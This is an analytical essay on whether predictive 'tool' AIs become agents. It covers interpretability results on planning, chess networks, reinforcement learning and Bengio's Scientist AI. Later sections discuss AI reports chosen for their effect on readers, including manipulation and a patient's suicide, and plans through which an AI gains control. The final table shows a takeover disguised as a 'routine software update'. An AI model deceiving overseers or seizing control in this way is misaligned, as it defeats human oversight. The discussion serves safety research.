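Karnofsky had imagined a human-quality prediction method running on better hardware. Yudkowsky replied that no amount of hardware would let the way people naturally plan produce a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube. People found such solutions by studying the puzzle's structure and writing a program that searches differently from a person. An oracle meant to outdo people would need to be able to do the same. This argument is convincing for problems like the cube, but not for every useful question, since running a known method on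 a faster computer is sometimes enough.

Yudkowsky found four components unexplained in Karnofsky's pseudocode: the planner, the understanding of the user's wishes, the world model, and `report`, the function that explains the result. The A* and cube examples concern the planner most directly, while his warnings about manipulation mostly concern the explanation that `report` produces. The two arguments use the idea of planning differently.

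### Four things called planning

In this debate, "planning" can refer to any of four processes, which a route program can illustrate:

- Choosing computations means settling what to work on next. A* does this when it picks a route to extend.
- Searching for an answer means comparing candidates against a stated test, such as length.
- Modelling a planner means predicting what someone else will choose. A program that forecasts a taxi driver's route has to represent where the driver wants to go.
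- Selecting outputs for their effects means choosing what to display because of what the display will bring about. A route program would do this if it displayed whichever route led drivers to buy the most fuel from a sponsor.

A system is an agent if and only if it selects its outputs for their effects. Karnofsky's tool comes close, because it ranks routes by what would happen if someone drove them. But it would display the same route even if the driver was going to ignore it. The fuel-selling program would not display a route that the driver was going to ignore, because that route would sell no fuel.

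### How the argument gets from search to agency

The four premises cover choosing computations and searching for answers, but not the effects of an output. Yudkowsky introduced those effects when he discussed the explanation step. He imagined a rule that selects explanations by how well they correct the user's beliefs, and a program that follows this rule is an agent.

Even if a system must search for its answers, a programmer could have it print every result in a fixed format, as Google Maps does with roads and distances. But users might not understand a very complicated plan presented that way, and programmers would then be tempted to select explanations by how well they work on people. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good warning about one way of building `report`, but it does not show that every system that searches well must select its outputs for their effects.

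Bostrom's warning about software that plans its own search suggests another path to agency, and Gwern repeats the warning in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He also counts choosing which part of an input to process among "actions internal to a computation", which he places on the same scale as running experiments in the world.

That scale leaves out an important difference. A* chooses among the unfinished routes in its queue, and picking one changes nothing outside the computer's memory. Choosing computations leads to outside action only if the options include something like renting more computers and the selection rule favours whatever speeds up the answer. A system that invents methods and runs its own code might meet both conditions. Yudkowsky's premise about original research therefore comes closer than his premises about A* to showing that a tool would be an agent, but it still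 needs these two assumptions.

The search argument also matters for transparency, whether or not the tool is an agent. Karnofsky described a tool as a transparent ranking of options, but if the search is selective, the user sees a ranking of only the options the search reached and cannot tell from the scoring rule which options it missed.

### How much work does prediction take?

Suppose a language model has to predict what follows "2021 =" in a text, and the answer is "43 × 47". The writer may have started with the two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. The model receives the product first, so it can give "43" a high probability only by factoring 2021 or by having memorized the answer. Predicting a text can therefore take more work than writing it.

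A mathematician may try many approaches to a proof over several months and publish only the one that worked. To give the correct next step a high probability, a predictor has to distinguish it from plausible wrong steps without access to the failed attempts. It could instead spread its probability over many continuations, which might be well calibrated for a hard theorem, but most of the proofs it generated would then be wrong. To be useful to someone who wants the proof, the predictor has to do much of the work of finding it.

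This matters for conditioning, which relies on the predicted work of human authors. Those authors exist only in the prediction, so the model has to do whatever computation replaces their work. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies to conditioning as far as search is concerned. The model has to represent people searching for an answer and, if they would succeed, find what they would find. It can do both while still selecting text by how likely it is rather than by how it will affect readers.

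A language model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) quote an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system which "takes constant time to produce the next token" cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues reply that models could still plan using simpler heuristics, as people do when they speak. If both points are right, a long search has to extend over many tokens of written reasoning, or an outside program has to organize it.

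### Where Scientist AI puts the search

Scientist AI still needs search even though it estimates truth instead of predicting text. Bengio and colleagues claim that a good Predictor would retain everything needed for next-token prediction. A user could recover the probability of a next word by asking how likely it is that the real continuation starts with that word.

An exact answer from this design would also require a loop that cannot finish. The Predictor would have to average over every combination of truth values for the unobserved statements that bear on the question, and fifty such statements already have more than a quadrillion combinations. The Explainer therefore proposes a small set of statements, and the system averages over those. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to make the computation efficient, not as a separate source of truth.

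The answer then depends on what the Explainer proposes, just as the answer from weighted A* depends on which routes it extends. If a conjecture becomes obvious once someone states the right lemma, but the Explainer never proposes that lemma, the Predictor may stay near its first guess. The system is meant to give an uncertain answer in that case, which is safer than a confident false one but of little use to a mathematician.

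So the design moves the search without removing it, but this still helps because it separates proposing from judging. An argument that looks plausible but does not support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes. Bengio and colleagues also specify that learned components that choose tool calls, such as database searches, should be judged by whether they lower the training loss, not by whether they lead to a preferred outcome in the world. These rules address the step from searching to selecting outputs for their effects, which the 2012 argument left open.

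It is less clear that people could inspect the creative part, even if any agency needed "for creative thought" sits in the scaffold. A scaffold for mathematical research might be a short loop that requests a lemma, has the Predictor rate it, stores it and repeats. An auditor could read that loop and learn almost nothing about which lemmas would appear, because a neural network proposes them. The main safety theorem treats the joint answer of the Predictor and Explainer as one prediction and does not cover agentic scaffolds. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that an inner optimizer, a goal-directed process that nobody specified, could in principle arise in the Predictor's weights.

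### Planning inside language models

In 2012 nobody could check whether a system trained to predict text would plan. Researchers can now look for planning inside such systems, and rhyming verse is a convenient test because the last word of a line constrains the words before it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from parts called features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. They used the copy to form hypotheses, which they tested on the original. When they gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

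When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

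The interventions matter because a model's internal state can reveal a future word even if the model does no planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict its later outputs from its internal state, but printing them takes no planning. The paper therefore sets two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular later word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that lead up to that word.

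Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", the model must choose "an" before it produces the noun. The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. The evidence from couplets was weaker. Changing the features for a rhyme sound made the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the middle of the line did not lead up to the new rhyme any better.

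Maar and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average internal difference between lines ending in one rhyme sound and lines ending in another, then added it at a single token. In one couplet, this changed the end of the second line from "every trick" to "sun and rain". They then removed the first line and the final word of each couplet and had the model complete what was left. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the second line led toward that rhyme.

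Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined the internal state of models of up to 70 billion parameters at the line break in a rhyming couplet. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from that state. But when they replaced it with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of cases. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

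These findings conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by intervening on the last word of the first line, but a model that only looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme would respond the same way. The change in the middle of the line is better evidence for planning. Together, the experiments show that some language models prepare for a word several tokens ahead, that larger models do it more, and that the mechanism varies. Maar and colleagues also found such preparation in models trained only to predict text, so prediction training alone can produce a simple form of search. Further training to follow instructions tended to strengthen the preparation.

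None of these experiments tested for goals outside the text. The "rabbit" features affect how a line ends, but no result suggests that the model chose the line for its effect on a reader. The word "planning" is also ambiguous here. Poets choose rhymes in advance, so a good predictor of poetry has to represent that choice, and modelling someone who searches for a rhyme may be the same computation as searching for one.

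### Look-ahead and search in chess

Chess allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can turn explicit search on and off. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a search through future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network reads a position once and gives a probability to each legal move.

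Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They then replaced the network's internal data for one square at a time with data from a slightly altered position. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Altering its data in one of the middle layers reduced the correct move's chances by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. A simple classifier could also predict that later move from the network's internal data with 92% accuracy. They concluded that the network had learned to look ahead in some positions, but did not claim that it does so in all of them.

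Later studies found a more complicated process. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and along several lines of play, depending on the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found largely parallel internal pathways for different candidate moves. In one position, the network gave checkmate in one move a probability of only 28.8% and another move 35.8%, a mistake they traced to too much weight on defence. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) likewise reports that learned preferences can override the network's look-ahead. Finding a search process inside a network therefore does not show that the process determines the output.

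Leela learned by playing games and being rewarded for winning, so it is not a pure predictor. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network of 270 million parameters only to predict the chance of winning after a given move, as estimated by Stockfish, a program that searches. The training data covered 15.3 billion possible moves in positions from human games. To play, a short program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

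This network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, with these results:

| Program | Searches when choosing a move? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
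| Leela, position-judging network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so the comparison is rough. Still, search adds at least 440 points to Leela's rating, and the predictor does not match the Stockfish searches it learned from. The predictor also depended on search for its training data, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time to produce. A system can answer a question well without an explicit search at that moment if another system has already searched many similar cases.

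The playing program is almost exactly Karnofsky's loop. It can evaluate every action because a chess position has only about 30 legal moves. All the difficulty is in the prediction function, as Tallinn had suspected in 2011. Goal-directed play comes from the line of ordinary code that picks the move with the best prediction. This supports Karnofsky's claim that programmers can separate calculating from acting, but it also shows that one line of code can join them again.

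### When a program can check the answer

Checking a mathematical proof can be far easier than finding it. Suppose a team of AI agents searches for a proof of an open conjecture, and a proof checker, a program that verifies formal proofs, accepts the result. People can read the proof as they would an oracle's answer, but agents produced it by choosing steps for what those steps would achieve.

This process hardly matters to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each step regardless of who proposed it or why. Mathematical proof is therefore the most favourable case for separating search from judgment, as Scientist AI tries to do. The same approach does not extend to a medical forecast or an economic plan, where no program can certify the answer. The proof also would not show that agents were necessary, since a system trained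 only to predict might have found the same argument.

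## Can a system that only predicts learn as well as one that acts?

Gwern would expect the system that only predicts to do worse. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that being able to choose what to examine, compute and try improves a system's answers even to plain factual questions.

### Gwern's levels of action

Gwern counts almost any choice that a learning system makes as an action, and sorts these choices by where they take effect:

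- **Within a computation.** A neural network can concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input, look things up in an external memory, or compute for longer on a hard question. Designers have to charge it for extra computing time, because a network that only minimizes its error would use all the time it could get.
- **In training.** Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps. A program can choose the size of each step, called the learning rate, and which examples to use next.
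- **In data selection.** An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat gains little from another dog, so it learns faster if it can ask for cats.
- **In network design.** A search program can try different numbers and kinds of layers and keep the design that works best.
- **In the outside world.** A system can run experiments or play games, and learn from the results.

Gwern's main example of the last level is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, which Gwern says made it as good as a professional. It then played against itself and became better than any person, partly by exploring positions that were not in the recorded games.

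The essay gives two reasons why such choices help. Most data points are predictable and teach a learner almost nothing, so choosing the informative ones saves effort. Success can also be too rare to appear in passive data. A robot arm moving at random will probably never grip anything, so a data set of its movements will contain no successful grips, whereas an agent can repeat and vary the movements that came closest to one.

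Gwern also acknowledges that systems that make these choices are harder to build, can need much more computing power, and use up some of their data learning how to choose. He still expects them to do better in the end, with a larger advantage on harder tasks.

### The active-learning example

In active learning, the learner chooses which data points to have labeled. The essay takes its figures for the benefit of doing this from a 2010 survey by Burr Settles.

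Suppose every bar of some alloy breaks at the same load, somewhere between 0 and 1 ton, and an engineer wants to find this load to within 0.001 tons. Each test shows only whether a bar breaks at the load applied. If the engineer tests *n* loads chosen at random, the nearest tested loads on either side of the breaking load will typically be about 1/*n* tons away from it, so getting within 0.001 tons takes on the order of 1,000 tests.

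The engineer could instead start at 0.5 tons, then test at 0.25 if the bar breaks or 0.75 if it holds. Each result halves the range that could contain the threshold, so after *k* tests the range is 2⁻ᵏ tons wide. Ten tests leave a range of 1/1,024 of a ton, just under 0.001. For an accuracy of ε, random testing needs on the order of 1/ε tests, while bisection needs about log₂(1/ε). To locate the threshold to within a millionth of a ton, random testing needs on the order of a million tests and bisection needs about 20.

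The saving is this large only because each test has an unambiguous result and there is a single threshold to find. It matters only if tests are expensive. If a laboratory has already published 1,000 random tests, a program that reads them can locate the threshold about as well as the engineer who ran ten.

The program in the example also doesn't have to act by itself. It could display "test 0.5 tons next", and a person could run the test and type in the result. Karnofsky suggested this in 2012 when he wrote that a tool could recommend collecting more data. With bisection, the person would have to approve only ten requests.

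### The inclusion proof

Gwern adds what he calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing but communicate, exactly as a tool does, so it can match the tool and can do better where acting helps.

In symbols, let *T* be the set of all policies (rules for behaving) open to a tool, *A* the set open to an agent, and *V*(π) the performance of a policy π. Since *A* contains everything in *T*,

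max *V*(π) over *A* ≥ max *V*(π) over *T*.

Gwern states two assumptions: that the agent has enough data to learn when it should stop acting, and that it will be in use long enough for later gains to outweigh what it loses by exploring. He also grants that someone could accept the proof and still think agents and tools equally intelligent, because the proof allows them to be equal.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible policies and doesn't show that training will find them. A larger set of policies is often harder to search. A program that wrote random words would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would earn almost no reward to learn from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason nobody yet trains language models to reason by experience alone. Gwern agrees that reinforcement learning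 is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

The proof also leaves out cost and safety. If *V* measures only the answers, an agent that runs a thousand expensive experiments to get slightly better answers counts as better than the tool. The larger set includes all the policies that would harm people, and *V* does not penalize them unless someone has defined it to do so. Finally, the proof compares an agent with a tool on its own, while Karnofsky's tool had a user who could run experiments.

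### Which of these actions are agency?

Attention, the mechanism that lets a network concentrate on part of its input, is no more a sign of agency than A*'s choice of which route to extend. When a language model processes the word "it", the model gives each earlier word a weight and combines information from those words in proportion. The weights change only the next numbers in the calculation. GPT-3 is built largely from attention layers, so if attention were agency, GPT-3 would have been an agent before anyone gave it a task, and Gwern's comparison of tools and agents would include hardly any tools.

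Choosing a learning rate is a closer case. A program that halves the learning rate when the error stops falling selects an output for its effect on later errors. But if it measures those errors on a fixed data set, it can lower them only by making the network fit the data better. Scoring the program by the network's errors on next month's questions from users would be more worrying, because the network could then do well by influencing what users ask.

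Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction. Their requirement of consequence invariance lets developers choose between saved versions of the Predictor by how well each fits the fixed data, but not by errors measured after deployment. Attention, learning rates, the choice of stored examples and the search for better network designs can all satisfy this requirement. A system that does not act can therefore use most of the improvements Gwern cites, and his argument against such systems depends mainly on the value of new data from outside.

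### What prediction on fixed text achieved

GPT-3 and its successors learned most of what they could do from text people had already written. They ran no experiments and requested no data, yet they learned to translate, program and answer questions in almost any field. This surprised people on both sides of the old debate. Karnofsky had expected narrower systems to do much of the work, while some who accepted the case against tools had assumed that such general ability would require agency.

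The computer scientist Boaz Barak used this record in a reply to Gwern. Barak accepted that people would build agents and find them useful, but argued that prediction on static data is the best way known to turn computing power into intelligence. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into learning to predict text, and only the small remainder into the further training that made it a useful chatbot. On this view, a future agent would be a very large predictor with a small acting component attached.

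Gwern answers this kind of argument by saying that predicting text is itself a way of learning from agents. People write text to do things, so a model that learns to continue it learns what people do in various situations. Researchers call this imitation learning, and Gwern's essay classes it as a form of reinforcement learning from recorded behaviour.

This explains well why fixed text worked better than the robot-arm example would suggest. The people who wrote the text had already done much of the exploring and tended to write down what worked, so it isn't a random sample of possible sentences. But the explanation also partly supports Barak, because it means a system can benefit from exploration without doing any itself. Gwern's argument then applies only to things that nobody has tried or recorded, such as the positions AlphaGo reached by playing against itself.

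### What reinforcement learning added

From 2024, developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model attempts a mathematics problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this training as central to the reasoning systems of 2024–2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. This is action in Gwern's sense because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, although it acts only on a checking program.

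Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 is a better measure of whether it can solve them at all.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems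 it solved in another benchmark and found at least one correct chain for 24 out of 25. They concluded that the training had made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, without adding new ones.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that could produce this result. A common training method has the model attempt the same problem several times, then scores each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two out of eight attempts are correct, they score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to produce the correct ones. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

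In five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. Cai and colleagues then had a teacher write solutions to a few problems at the edge of each model's ability, trained the model on those solutions, and applied reinforcement learning afterwards. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the base models. The difficulty is the same as with the robot arm, but here the learner that acts also fails to improve by trial and error alone, and a teacher's recorded solutions help it do so.

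Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only occasionally solve, raised pass@128 as well, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The models needed some earlier exposure to a new kind of story before reinforcement learning could carry the skill over to problems set in it. This failed when the new kind made up 0.1% of the original training data but succeeded at 1%.

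Shen and colleagues found both effects in chess. They trained models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made, though it also strengthened some wrong ones. Pass@1 rose steadily, while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models.

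A small change to a model can have a large effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 problems from a difficult American mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% alone. Each substitution also affects everything the base model writes afterwards, so the substitutions influence more than 4% of the reasoning.

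On balance, these results support Barak about where most of the ability in such models comes from, but reinforcement learning still matters. A user who can't check answers gets little from a model that is right once in 256 attempts. Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets 90% of steps right completes it about 12% of the time, and one that gets 99% right completes it about 82% of the time.

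In the chess experiments, the best share of training compute to use for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Barak's figure for GPT-3.5 is therefore a poor guide to later systems. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they can't show how much reinforcement learning adds to models of that size.

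### Can Scientist AI tell cause from correlation?

The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes a practical argument against Bengio's design that is close to Gwern's. It argues that the best science involves actively seeking information, so Bengio's team will "always be behind" laboratories that let their AI explore. It also makes a stronger, theoretical claim that a system which neither acts nor starts from causal assumptions cannot work out what causes what, however much more data of the same kind it gets. The alloy example is different, because 1,000 random tests do eventually find the threshold there.

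Suppose that half of all patients with some illness have mild cases and half have severe ones. Whether or not they take a certain drug, 90% of mild patients and 30% of severe patients recover. If 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe patients take the drug, 78% of those who take it recover, compared with 42% of those who don't, because most of those who take it have mild cases.

A data set that records only who took the drug and who recovered fits this explanation, *W*₁, and also fits *W*₂, in which the drug really raises the chance of recovery from 42% to 78%. Both give the data the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

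*P*(*W*₁ | *D*) / *P*(*W*₂ | *D*) = *P*₀(*W*₁) / *P*₀(*W*₂).

The system's relative confidence in the two explanations stays the same no matter how many patients it sees.

A randomized trial can settle the question. If a coin decides who gets the drug, both groups contain equal shares of mild and severe cases. Under *W*₁, 60% of each group should then recover, while under *W*₂ the rates should still be 78% and 42%. A predictor can learn as much from reading about the trial as it could from running it. If it reads that a coin assigned the drug and that 60% recovered in both groups, it can reject *W*₂.

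The theoretical claim therefore fails for any question that someone has already tested and reported well enough. Bengio and colleagues plan to include medical studies, repeated measurements, and records of how AI systems used tools and what happened in the training data. Their prior also ranges over causal models, so the system starts with some causal assumptions. A commenter on the forum post adds that people's statements about what causes what are useful evidence because they are usually right.

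The post's author replied that a system limited to such evidence would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. This goes too far, since a reader can combine the results of old experiments to reach a conclusion nobody has drawn. But the reply is right about questions that no existing experiment settles, where an honest predictor can only report that it is uncertain.

### Who chooses the next experiment?

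On 16 April 2026, Rob Wiblin interviewed Bengio for the podcast 80,000 Hours and asked whether systems that can't run experiments would be less intelligent. Bengio answered that making the best prediction from the available information is a separate problem from deciding what information to collect, and that a good predictor helps with both. It can estimate an experiment's information gain, the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty:

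gain = *H*(*W* | *D*) − E[*H*(*W* | *D*, result)].

*H* measures uncertainty in bits, and E means the average over possible results. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A large randomized trial would remove nearly all of it, so its gain is almost 1 bit. Another survey that records only drug use and recovery would remove none of it, so its gain is 0. People could run the trial themselves, or a separate agent could run it under a guardrail that blocks harmful experiments.

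This improves on Karnofsky's suggestion that a tool could recommend collecting more data, because it gives a way to rank the options. It is also slower than letting the system explore. Bengio and colleagues allow the results of a search or an experiment to inform the answer to a current question, but new observations can enter the training data only in a later training run. Bengio acknowledged in the interview that the system would need retraining or further training to absorb them, and hoped to use other researchers' work on continual learning. This delay hardly matters for a medical trial that takes a year, but a programming agent can test hundreds of changes in an hour, and a system that has to wait for its next training run could fall well behind.

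Wiblin also asked whether a system trained this way would be clumsy at practical tasks such as using a web page. Bengio replied that it could learn from recordings of any agent's actions and their results. Gwern's essay describes a weakness in this kind of learning. Go programs that learned only from human games could have serious difficulty with ladders, which are long chases across the board, because good players rarely play them out and so the records contain few examples.

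Such mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of error at each step, and its first error puts it in an unfamiliar situation where every later step goes wrong. Over 50 steps it will make about 11 errors on average, while a system that has practised recovering from its mistakes would make about half an error. Scientist AI might at least recognize that the situation is unfamiliar and say how uncertain it is, but it would still lack the skill to recover.

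### Might Scientist AI be more capable?

In the same interview, Bengio said his design could turn out more capable than current systems. One reason is that its explanations have to be consistent, which isn't required of a language model's written reasoning. He also expects a model that captures causes to work better when circumstances change. For example, the number of people who take a drug may change from year to year, while the drug's effect on the body stays the same.

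Wiblin doubted this, because companies would presumably invest more in the idea if it gave them better models. Bengio replied that the companies didn't yet understand it, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to existing methods. The lack of investment is weak evidence either way, since a company might ignore a good idea that requires a new kind of training data.

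The paper that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 supplied the mathematics, but its accuracy results describe what happens with enough data and computing power, and don't show how the design would compare with a reinforcement-trained model of the same cost. LawZero plans to test this by training models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and by retraining larger existing ones. Bengio said that most of the open models his team tried for the second test lost points on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A lower score after retraining would therefore not show that the new method had made the model less capable.

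## Is advice safer than action when people carry it out?

Even if a system that never acts can answer as well as one that does, its answers change the world once people carry them out. Karnofsky relied on those people for safety, because they can reject a bad plan, ask for another, or stop partway if it goes wrong. His critics replied that this protection depends on how well people understand the plan, and that on a hard problem they may understand only what the system explains.

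### The reporting problem

A driver can see on a map where a route goes, but in 2012 Yudkowsky gave two examples of advice that a user couldn't check so easily. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, might recommend a pawn move because of a tree of billions of possible continuations, which nobody could read in full. An oracle might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but no person could follow the reasoning well enough to confirm that the protein folds as predicted. The user has to take such answers on faith or ask for a simpler explanation. To give a simpler explanation, the program needs a rule for choosing one.

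Programmers might respond by requiring plans to be understandable. Yudkowsky thought other things would then go wrong, and used a forum commenter's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the disease is incurable, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide. This outcome meets the request, since the disease is gone at no cost, and it makes the prediction of an early death accurate.

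The example shows a dilemma about how to score a report. A rule that rewards accurate beliefs in the reader gives the discouraging report a high score, because the patient expected to die soon and did. If the rule rewards good outcomes instead, the program can score well by reporting a falsehood that leads people to act in the right way. The programmers also have to define a good outcome, and if they choose the patient's happiness, the highest-scoring report might be one that persuades the patient to take drugs.

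Another commenter objected that the report was wrong by its own standard, because a program that counts death as a cure should have predicted a cure. The objection is correct about the report's wording, but a report that predicted only the early death would avoid it.

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong found the same difficulty with a rule that favours summaries people will later agree were good. A plan that changes people's brains to make them agree would score very well. He added that programmers can't find a better rule by comparing sample summaries unless they already know what the summarized plans do. They could train the program on small problems with known answers, but this wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect everyone's future.

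### Choosing the answer and the presentation separately

A participant in the 2012 discussion replied that a tool would tend to choose its answer by one criterion and its presentation by another. In Karnofsky's notation, the tool first finds the plan *a* that maximizes *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)) and then prints *R*(*a*), where *R* is a fixed rule for turning a plan into a report, as in Google Maps. The tool could choose the discouraging report only if it searched over plans and reports together and scored each pair by what would happen after the patient read the report.

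The participant admitted that this reply combined several assumptions about how programmers would build such systems, but maintained that someone would have to program the harmful behaviour specifically. This is a convincing answer to the disease example, because the dilemma arises when a program optimizes its reports for their effects, and a programmer can leave out that optimization.

A program that only gives advice still needs a fixed rule for what its reports mention. In his exchange with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky gave the example of a plan that frees a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. If the program has no information that people value their music, its summary may mention only the free storage. Listing every consequence wouldn't help, since the list would never end. To write a useful summary, the program therefore needs some representation of what people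 care about, even if nothing in it favours deception.

An omission is easier to correct than manipulation, provided the user thinks to ask about what was left out. If the user asks what will happen to existing files, a tool with a fixed reporting rule should answer accurately, but a program that selects reports for their effects would choose this answer for its effects too.

### Would the best plan turn the tool into an agent?

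Armstrong's other argument would apply even to a tool that reports honestly. In *Tools want to become agents*, it runs as follows:

1. A user gives the tool a goal, and the tool looks for the best plan that the user's money, energy and influence allow.
2. The best plan uses the available resources most effectively.
3. The AI is one of those resources, and for almost any goal it is the most effective one.
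4. The best plan therefore has the AI pursue the goal as an agent.

A tool AI's plan could turn the tool into an agent without stating this openly. Armstrong suggested that the conversion might be a side effect of something complicated, or that the plan might copy the tool's software into an agent. The plan might also lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

The premise about looking for the best plan holds only if the tool can evaluate almost any plan. A commenter pointed out that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. It also can't recommend rebuilding Google Maps as an agent, because it ranks only routes. Karnofsky's program for general problems, by contrast, went through "all possible actions", which would include giving the program control of a bank account.

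The premise about effectiveness depends on the scoring rule. A programmer could subtract points for any plan that gives an AI control, but the rule would also have to recognize plans that do so indirectly. The same commenter suggested asking for a finite task and telling the tool to stop afterwards. Armstrong replied that a tool can print a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn the tool into an agent when people carry it out. He was right, because an instruction to stop ends the program's run but doesn't limit the plan's later effects.

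Whether the AI is the best resource for a task depends on its abilities and on what it can represent. A chess program, for example, is not the best resource for curing a disease. Another commenter thought that a tool would consider converting itself into an agent only if it could model its own workings and possible changes to them. A tool without such a model might still recommend building some other agent, or a plan that accidentally destroys the tool.

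The conclusion also uses the word "agent" too broadly when it includes tools just because people obey them. A chess player who always plays the computer's move lets it make the decisions, but the computer still doesn't choose moves for their effect on the player. Such obedience can still be dangerous, because nobody is checking the advice.

People could reject a plan that gives the AI control, and whether this protects them depends on what the program scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital asks for a plan to shorten its waiting times:

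| Plan, as the report describes it | Chance it works if carried out | Chance the hospital approves it | Chance it works after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff introduce a new schedule | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| The AI takes control of all bookings | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| The AI takes control of all bookings, which the report calls a routine software update | 90% | 90% | 81% |

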